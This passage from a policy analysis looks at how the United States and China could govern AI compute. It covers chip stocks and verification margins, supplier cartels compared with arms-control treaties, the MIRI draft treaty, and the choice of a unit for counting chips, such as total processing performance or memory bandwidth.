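The ratio of American to Chinese compute does not show whether China has enough to train a particular model. Harithas argues that the United States should ask whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders, instead of tracking the national total. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, which does not require parity.

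China has had enough compute to reach a fixed training threshold for some time. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, takes about 30,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. China's stock at the end of 2025 could in principle have supported nearly 70 such runs at once. In the low case, its 2030 stock could support about 240.

The largest American runs are also growing, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of large clusters, found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The largest data centre held 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. If that pace continued, the largest site would hold about 6 million at the end of 2027, more than all of China in the low case, and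 19 million a year later, more than all of China in the high case.

The largest AI sites probably can't keep growing at this pace until 2030, when a single site would need over half of all the compute in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine that year would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. If those were Nvidia's Rubin chips, each worth nearly nine H100s, the machine would have the compute of about 18 million H100s. China's total stock would be well below that in the low case and more than twice that in the high case.

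Even if China has enough chips in total, they are spread over many owners and sites, and many are busy answering users. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would equal about 80,000 H100s, the size of the world's largest site in August 2024. In early 2025, Harithas thought China could already match the 100,000-GPU clusters of the time and might keep up as they grew to 500,000. Horinger's size suggests that China has since fallen behind in how much computing power it has at a single site too, though Beijing could choose to pool more of its chips.

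### The case that the window is closing

The verification half of the argument for an early agreement depends on Koopmanschap and Barten's prediction that the search for hidden chips will fail first. Every year without a register adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

By the table's rough estimates, inspectors could rule out a secret 10²⁶ run only if they were sure that fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents were missing from their count. That was 1.5% of China's stock at the end of 2025. By 2030 it would be 0.4% in the low case and 0.06% in the high case, and it is hard to imagine a count that accurate. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same capability each year, this threshold would fall below 10,000 within two years, which is about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

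The margin is smaller for the United States, where it was 0.2% at the end of 2025 and would be under 0.01% in 2030. Chinese inspectors would therefore have a harder time counting chips than American inspectors would, although American chips are more concentrated in very large sites, which makes them easier to count. A much higher threshold would help both sides. A threshold that rose as fast as the chip stocks would keep the margin constant, but it would also permit ever larger training runs.

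Harithas observes that China's absolute level of compute is rising, and uses this to argue for export controls. Someone who wants a treaty can use the same observation to argue for signing one while China still has few enough chips for a cap to keep it below the dangerous level.

### The case that the leader can wait

The figures that support waiting to negotiate a treaty come mostly from people defending export controls, and applying them to the timing of a treaty requires a further inference. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no chip exports and no smuggling the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Bresnick calls the controls "a delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon more time. If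 the American lead keeps growing until 2028, an American negotiator seems to lose little by waiting, and might hope to get better terms from a rival that is further behind.

This works if the low case is right and the lead is what matters. A lead of 42 to 1 instead of 7 to 1 would make it much less likely that a Chinese laboratory could match the best American one. But China's stock of chips grows in both cases, so a larger lead would do little to address concerns about a fixed danger level or hidden chips. The lead also depends on the measure used. Memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for much of the work of running models, and by that measure Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

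The consequences of waiting depend on which case comes true. Over 2027, China's stock would grow by about 0.4 million H100-equivalents in the low case, which would make little difference to an inspector's work, and would double in the high case. Much of the evidence will arrive that year, as the foreign memory runs out and it becomes clear whether CXMT's new lines can replace it.

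## Can a group of supplier states govern compute, or does it take an arms control treaty?

If the United States puts off a treaty with China, it relies on export controls in the meantime. These controls need the cooperation of other supplier states but not China's consent. A limit on what China builds at home needs China to sign a treaty. Both approaches have Cold War precedents, which differ on four points.

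| | Supplier cartel | Arms control treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must consent? | The states that make the goods | Every state that the limit binds |
| What is restricted? | Sales to outsiders | What the members own, make or do |
| Who verifies? | Each supplier polices its own exporters | Members check one another, from space or on the ground |
| What if the target learns to make the goods? | The cartel loses its hold, product by product | The limit still applies, but inspectors have more plants to watch |

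*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of an AI treaty, which borrows from both supplier groups and arms control treaties. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

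### Supplier cartels before AI

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered munitions, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, including semiconductors. A member could sell an item under full embargo only if all the others agreed. Companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sales became public only in 1987.

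COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work two years later without COCOM's veto over members' exports. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each government then decides its own licences. China is not a member, but Russia is, and the list changes only by consensus, so Wassenaar is a poor place to agree on new controls against Russia's partners.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for nuclear exports, is a closer parallel to the chip controls because its founders were reacting to a country that had learned to use what they sold it.

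### What denial did to India

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation, and the main supplier states began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, which they published in 1978. That year the US Congress also barred nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons that kept some of their facilities closed to inspectors, as India did with several of its own.

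By then Indian engineers had the Canadian power reactor design. They finished a reactor in Rajasthan that Canada had left incomplete, then built more of the same type. In 1985 they started up Dhruva, a large research reactor that was not under international inspection and made plutonium for weapons. India tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power.

The suppliers' refusal to export made India's nuclear programme slower and smaller. The Indian government had planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 and had about 2,700. Engineering problems and a lack of money account for part of the shortfall. The 24 years between India's nuclear tests were also partly its own choice, so the suppliers' refusal does not explain the whole gap.

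The suppliers also kept some bargaining power over India. In 2008, 34 years after its first nuclear test, they could no longer stop it from building reactors or bombs, but it still wanted foreign uranium and larger reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave it access to both by exempting it from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. In return, India agreed to open 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building, and it kept the other eight closed to inspectors.

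China's position in 7-nanometre logic chips is something like India's in reactors around 1980. China has the technique but makes inferior versions in modest numbers, as India did. Low output matters more for AI chips, because a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, whereas a country that wants to match the largest American training runs needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Supply restrictions that only reduce output would have done little to prevent an Indian bomb, but they can still keep a Chinese laboratory behind.

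### The chip groupings of 2023 to 2026

The present controls on chipmaking tools began as a much looser arrangement than COCOM. In January 2023 the United States reached an informal agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, and both introduced their own restrictions later that year. The three governments have no veto over one another's sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, argues that Chinese fabs could buy so many DUV machines because the Dutch and Japanese rules never fully matched the American ones.

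The MATCH Act, the proposed remedy, would give allies 150 days to align their controls. If they failed, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to foreign tools that use US software, technology or components, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. The House version puts more weight on coercion and the Senate version on incentives, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds them identical in substance. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised objections to the bill when he visited Washington in June, according to van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026). COCOM's members had all agreed to its vetoes, whereas the MATCH Act would extend American jurisdiction over allies that missed the deadline.

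The MATCH Act's sponsors also accept that its reach will shrink. The bill targets tools that adversaries "cannot build themselves", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, so the case for controlling a machine would weaken once a Chinese toolmaker learned to copy it.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025, had seven founding signatories and 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bhandari (2026) notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that some commentators have called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints, but he found no licensing requirements attached to it. The State Department said at the launch that it was "not about isolating others", as The Tribune reported in *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

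The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the group's founding text, commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage", "seek" and "intend". In the passage closest to export controls, they recognise the importance of cooperating on the enforcement of "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own. The declaration contains no common control list, gives no member a say over another's sales, sets no quotas and provides for no inspections.

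A second text, the San Francisco Declaration, goes slightly further. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed it on 15 November 2026, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it in full. The signatories define sensitive technologies broadly enough to include the means of producing them, and call protecting these technologies "a shared endeavor". They plan working groups and propose five subjects for them, from supply-chain cooperation to the security of AI systems. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* reports an agreement to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, but the declaration contains neither a list nor a promise to write one. A group of chip suppliers would have little to withhold without ASML and TSMC, but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among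 the first ten signatories. The Dutch were expected to sign a week later.

### Limits by consent

Arms control treaties are built around what the other side can check. SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos but could not see how many missiles were in storage or how many warheads each one carried. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Both then put more warheads on their missiles, which the freeze allowed.

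The INF treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspections to confirm compliance. For thirteen years each side could keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. They could not go inside, but they could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases x-ray it. The x-rays mattered because the Soviet plant still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to verify, since their appearance reveals little about what they can do. Countries can also withdraw from a treaty, as the United States did from this one in 2019, citing Russian violations.

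The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better guide to regulating an ordinary industry. Its members declared 97 chemical weapons plants and have destroyed most of them under inspection. Members also open civilian chemical plants to inspectors, and the US Congress had to pass a law in 1998 to bind American companies. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

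### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades. Their proposed treaty would limit training runs and where chips can be located.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, using only listed methods |
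| Training below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, by speed or memory | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have exceeded the limit. The drafters set the limit low and would also restrict research on training methods, because they expect better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. They would check on researchers through interviews, employment monitoring and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

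A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to register every larger cluster, would update the register at least every 90 days and would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, an undeclared cluster just within the size limit could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks and break the rule on further training of existing models. The cluster limit is therefore much less effective at enforcing that rule than at enforcing the main training ban.

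The draft's rules for new chips are much the same as those in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, including a halt at any plant that inspectors cannot track. Monitors would cover logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. The treaty's governing council could cap the world's annual output. Members could trade chips freely as long as the treaty's technical body tracked them, while outsiders would normally get neither chips nor tools.

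The rule on chipmaking tools is stricter and would directly affect China's independence in chipmaking. Any sale, even inside one country, would need the unanimous approval of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Washington could stop the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier from equipping SMIC, and Beijing could stop Applied Materials from equipping an American fab. The treaty's technical body could also prohibit research on better AI chips and ways to make them. China would then have to accept a freeze while its fabs were still well behind TSMC.

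At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. For suspected hidden sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so either government could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but drops its most useful feature, the presumption that the inspection will take place. As a fallback, both powers would keep spying on each other, and the treaty would forbid interference with satellites and other technical means of doing so.

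Enforcement starts with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. If those fail, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities inside or outside member states. The other members agree not to retaliate. The drafters cite operations against Iran and Iraq as precedents for sabotage and bombing. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to treat a strike on its own data centres as lawful policing.

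Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that imports its chips might comply, because its stock would wear out without replacements anyway. China could refuse and keep its fabs running. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

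They also concede that no government is ready to sign. They propose starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a pledge not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and building from there.

### Does domestic production force the change?

Some argue that a treaty must replace governance by supplier states, because China now makes its own AI chips and only a treaty can cap its compute.

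Export controls can slow the Chinese chipmaker SMIC but cannot hold it to an agreed number of chips, and China's domestic production will not necessarily lead to a negotiated limit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the year Western countries founded the export control group COCOM, but the first US-Soviet agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons, SALT I, came 23 years later. COCOM kept restricting computer sales to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT and INF arms control talks. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In both cases, domestic production took away the suppliers' ability to impose a limit, but it did not by itself make anyone willing to negotiate one.

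An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is more favorable to denial. Scher and Thiergart allowed that strong chip controls and very strong protection of trained models might preserve the American lead, in which case Washington could govern frontier AI through domestic law alone, "at least in the short term". By their 2025 estimate, though, an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that is roughly right, the chip lead is not large enough for Washington to restrain its own companies for long.

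Whether supplier states are enough also depends on the limit's purpose. If the United States only wants to stay ahead, it can keep denying China chips and tools for as long as they are scarce there. Chinese production makes that policy less effective each year, but not pointless. If the United States wants both countries to stop at some level, any lasting arrangement needs China's agreement. That was true even when China bought all its best chips abroad, because China would have wanted proof that American laboratories had stopped too. Domestic production rules out one alternative, in which the United States restrains itself and holds China back with an embargo.

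Denying China chips also affects what each side would have to concede to reach that agreement. The Cairo Review essay points out that Beijing answered the chip controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, of which China is the dominant supplier. So each side now has cartel-like control over supplies the other needs, and each could offer to loosen it.

### Denying outsiders and inspecting members

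The two models can also work together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they may buy and use civilian nuclear technology. Members may not supply fissile material or the equipment for making it to any country without nuclear weapons unless that country accepts inspection of the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group turns this requirement into detailed export rules. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

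Scher and colleagues would apply this bargain to chips, letting a country make and own AI chips only if it accepts monitoring. They think the United States and China would need it even if they agreed with each other, because other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years. Export controls also help with inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need.

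Nuclear history also shows the limits of such a bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep their weapons and don't have to open all their facilities to inspectors. An AI version would have to inspect those two countries most closely, which nuclear diplomacy never achieved. It would also need China to join as a supplier, since Huawei could otherwise sell to anyone the cartel refused. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but later built more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

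Pax Silica would be an awkward starting point for the supplier half. Thirty-five countries have signed its separate AI statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). To enforce a cap through the group, members would have to accept limits at home and then invite in China, whose supply chains they joined the group to avoid.

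## In what unit should a treaty count compute when the two sides run different chips?

After SALT I froze missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile. A treaty on compute would create a similar incentive, because each side could build more of whatever the treaty left uncounted. The choice of unit would also decide how many chips each side could keep, because Nvidia's lead over Huawei is much larger in arithmetic speed than in memory speed, and Huawei links more chips into a single machine. Koopmanschap and Barten mention total FLOP, FLOP per second and total processing performance (TPP) as possible units but do not choose one, and their scheme works with any of them.

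### Runs, clusters, stocks and power

A treaty could limit the total FLOP of a training run, the speed of a cluster, the combined speed of all the chips in a country, or an input such as electricity.

Total FLOP is the unit that depends least on whose chips do the work. A run of 10²⁵ operations is the same size on Nvidia and Huawei chips, though the time it takes differs. Huawei's deputy chairman announced in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the company's largest system, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs and has a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8 bits. At 40% of that speed, it would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and nearly a year to reach 10²⁶.

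Those two numbers are the main thresholds now in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, secure it and report serious incidents. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In July the EU postponed many of the act's duties for high-risk systems, but not the rules for general-purpose models (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

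Two American states use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the European threshold, the state thresholds trigger duties, whereas the MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴.

A treaty limit in total FLOP has two weaknesses. Inspectors can check it only if they know what the chips were doing, and a developer could split a run into parts or record some of the training as other work. The limit also loosens as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained on a given amount of compute is rising rapidly. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The MIRI draft lets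 the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Drafters would also have to define the unit explicitly, because even official documents confuse total operations with operations per second, according to Digital Magazin.

A limit on clusters is easier to inspect, because the hardware stays in place after the job ends, but it requires a definition of a cluster. The US export rule of October 2022 defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), according to KPMG. Huawei's SuperPoD has 160 cabinets spread over 1,000 square metres, so that volume would hold only part of it. Xu says that Huawei's optical links reach over 200 metres, and developers can also train across several buildings. A treaty would do better to define a cluster by its network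 connections than by its volume.

A national stock needs no such boundary, but every chip in it needs a conversion rate.

### How total processing performance works

The US government has a formula for converting chips, which it wrote for export controls. The legal text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs the controls:

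TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers by convention count it as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. A chip that supports several number formats can have several TPP values, and the rule uses the highest. The rule also uses the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Many chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers often advertise the higher speed that results.

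Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes different number formats comparable. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold in the American rule, with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The rule also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies. This stops buyers from getting around the threshold with many small, fast chips. A treaty that added up the TPP of every chip would not need the density test.

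Officials have already used TPP to measure quantities of chips as well as single chips. A licence exception from early 2025 let exporters send one customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. That is the TPP of about 1,700 H100s. Companies applying for a licence to export AI chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

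### One cap in two units

Huawei lists the Ascend 950DT at 1 petaflop per second at 8 bits and 2 petaflops at 4 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000 at either precision. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5 petaflops at 4 bits, according to Epoch AI, which makes its TPP 54,000. One B300 therefore equals 6.75 Ascends by TPP but only two by memory bandwidth, because its memory delivers 8 terabytes per second to the Ascend's 4.

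Suppose a treaty allows each side the compute of 1,000 B300s. The table shows what China could install if it used only 950DTs. Costs are based on Epoch AI's assumed prices of $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT.

| | American side: B300s | Chinese side: 950DTs under a TPP cap | Chinese side: 950DTs under a bandwidth cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 6,750 | 2,000 |
| Total TPP (millions) | 54 | 54 | 16 |
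| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8,000 | 27,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of chips | $40 million | $135 million | $40 million |

A cap in TPP would give both sides the same arithmetic but give China 3.4 times the memory bandwidth, while a cap in bandwidth would give the United States 3.4 times the arithmetic. China would therefore prefer the cap in TPP, and the United States the cap in bandwidth. China's advantage under a TPP cap is partly theoretical, because it would have to build and pay for the extra chips, and it is short of the high-bandwidth memory they need.

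For whole countries, the effect of the unit depends on the level of the cap. In Epoch AI's projection for 2028, Huawei's output with Chinese memory is just under 1 million H100-equivalents by arithmetic (about 1% of Nvidia's) but 2.8 million by bandwidth (3.2%). If a treaty limited each side to 2 million H100-equivalents of new chips a year, Huawei would not have to cut its output under the arithmetic unit but would have to cut it by more than a quarter under the bandwidth unit. Nvidia would have to cut its output by about 98% under either, so at a cap this low China has more reason than the United States to contest the choice of unit.

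The two sides could at first avoid agreeing on a conversion rate between their chips by freezing their stocks or cutting them by the same proportion. But chips wear out, and a treaty would have to specify how many new ones could replace them. If each old chip could be replaced with a new one, Nvidia's faster product cycle would let the computing power of the American stock grow much faster than that of the Chinese stock under the freeze.

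### What the units leave out

Number formats complicate even TPP, whose formula assumes that halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed. That holds for the Ascend 950 but not for Nvidia's B300, which has extra capacity for 4-bit work that does not speed up 8-bit work. The B300's 8-bit peak is about 4.5 petaflops, which makes it equal to 4.5 Ascend 950s by 8-bit speed but 6.75 by TPP. Epoch AI converts most chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed. A cap set that way would allow the United States 50% more B300s than a cap set at the TPP of the same number of H100s, while the number of Ascend 950s allowed would not change. A treaty that used H100-equivalents would have to specify the conversion method.

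TPP also ranks Huawei's own chips oddly. According to Xu, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs peaks at about 300 petaflops, or about 0.78 petaflops per chip. That is the 16-bit speed, so the 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, well above the 8,000 of its successor, the 950. But the 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point format and runs 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed. The 950 is therefore over a quarter faster for 8-bit training, even though its TPP is about a third lower.

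Huawei's own formats could start another dispute. Xu says the company's 8-bit format, HiF8, is nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers. If this is right, an American negotiator could argue that HiF8 operations should count double. Huawei plans a 4-bit format, HiF4, for the Ascend 960 in late 2027, and claims it will also be more precise than rival formats. Checking such claims would take training experiments, because the number of bits alone does not determine how useful a format is.

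Neither TPP nor memory bandwidth measures the links between chips. A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has a TPP of about 66 million, the same as 8,192 unconnected 950DTs. About 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, have the same TPP. Huawei's machine joins all its chips in one fast network, whereas Nvidia's bandwidth per chip falls from 900 gigabytes per second inside a rack to about 100 between racks. On paper this is a large advantage for Huawei, and a unit that excludes it would undercount Chinese systems.

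The real advantage is hard to measure. Any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so data between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Huawei publishes how fast each chip can send data into the network, but not the bisection bandwidth, which is how fast one half of the machine can send data to the other half. An agreement that counted interconnect would need this figure or a test to measure it.

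The best unit also depends on the type of work. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same logic die and have the same TPP, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT. The lower bandwidth is enough for reading prompts, which is the 950PR's main job. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so bandwidth usually limits its speed. Huawei sells the 950DT for writing answers and for training. A TPP cap would count the two chips as equal, and a bandwidth cap would count the 950PR as 40% of a 950DT.

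Software can matter almost as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Nvidia's real lead over Huawei is probably larger than the gap in published specifications because its software is more mature, but the lead will shrink if Chinese developers improve Huawei's software.

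One measured comparison suggests that the best exchange rate lies between those given by TPP and memory bandwidth. In the Chinese media reports of December 2026, the 950DT ran a DeepSeek model at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, the predecessor of the B300. The 950DT has 22% of the B200's TPP of about 36,000 and 50% of its memory bandwidth. The geometric mean of those two ratios is 33%, which is within the measured range. The comparison is rough and covers only one model, so it supports a compromise between the two units but not a specific exchange rate.

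### How supercomputer controls outgrew their unit

Governments have already had to replace a unit of computing power because hardware changed. From the early 1990s, Western export controls measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The American control level was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000. A lower threshold for some exports was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985.

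Raising the level did not help, because the CTP formula had become misleading. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also gave clusters of ordinary processors about as much credit as vector machines, the specialised supercomputers that mattered more for national security.

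Since 1999, experts had suggested replacements, such as counting processors or including the speed of memory and of the links between processors. The bureau rejected these ideas because they were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. It chose Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only 64-bit operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second. With the control level set at 0.75 weighted teraflops, the controls covered vector machines starting at a peak of 0.83 trillion operations per second, but ordinary clusters only starting at 2.5 trillion.

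Officials chose that level partly because Chinese engineers had already built clusters from ordinary processors that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and officials accepted that controls could not keep such machines out of Chinese hands. The bureau called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation" of how well ordinary clusters performed in practice. The 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to the change in December 2005, eight months after the United States proposed its control level, and the American rule followed in April 2006. The members have kept the unit but raised the level, for example at their December 2015 meeting, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

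APP is of little use for AI because it excludes calculations on short numbers. Officials left these out in 2006 because counting them exaggerated a computer's scientific value, but governments now worry about AI, and AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

The U.S. AI chip controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100, kept nearly all their arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with simpler ones based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

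### Choosing a unit

The table compares five candidates. The middle column shows how many 950DTs China could keep for each B300 on the American side.

| Unit | 950DTs per B300 | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6.75 | China, if it can build enough chips |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | United States |
| Limits on both TPP and bandwidth | 2 to 6.75, depending on the limits | The side whose chips better match the ratio of the limits |
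| Measured throughput | Depends on the model and software | The side that can make its chips look slow |
| Power | Depends on the efficiency of each site | United States |

TPP is the simplest unit to administer, because inspectors can check it on a single chip and the formula is already in use. But a TPP limit favors chips that combine fast memory with modest arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H20, which has far less arithmetic performance than the H100 but slightly faster memory. A state could also ship chips with part of their speed locked by software and unlock it later. Inspectors could guard against this by measuring the logic dies. The US rules already estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of its dies by the density of the manufacturing process. For the Ascend 950 this gives about 90 billion transistors, and a declared speed far below that of other chips with a similar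 count would need an explanation.

A limit on memory bandwidth fits how inspectors would probably count chips, which is by tracking high-bandwidth memory, since few plants make it. However, it rewards designers who attach more arithmetic capacity to each unit of memory, as Nvidia is already doing. Some chips also keep much of their data in memory on the logic die and would barely count toward a limit on external memory.

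Limits on both quantities are harder to design around if exceeding either one breaks the treaty. The 2022 rule failed because a chip could escape it by staying under either limit. The United States seems to have since adopted a stricter form for single chips. *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reports that the US licensing rule of January 2026 requires both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

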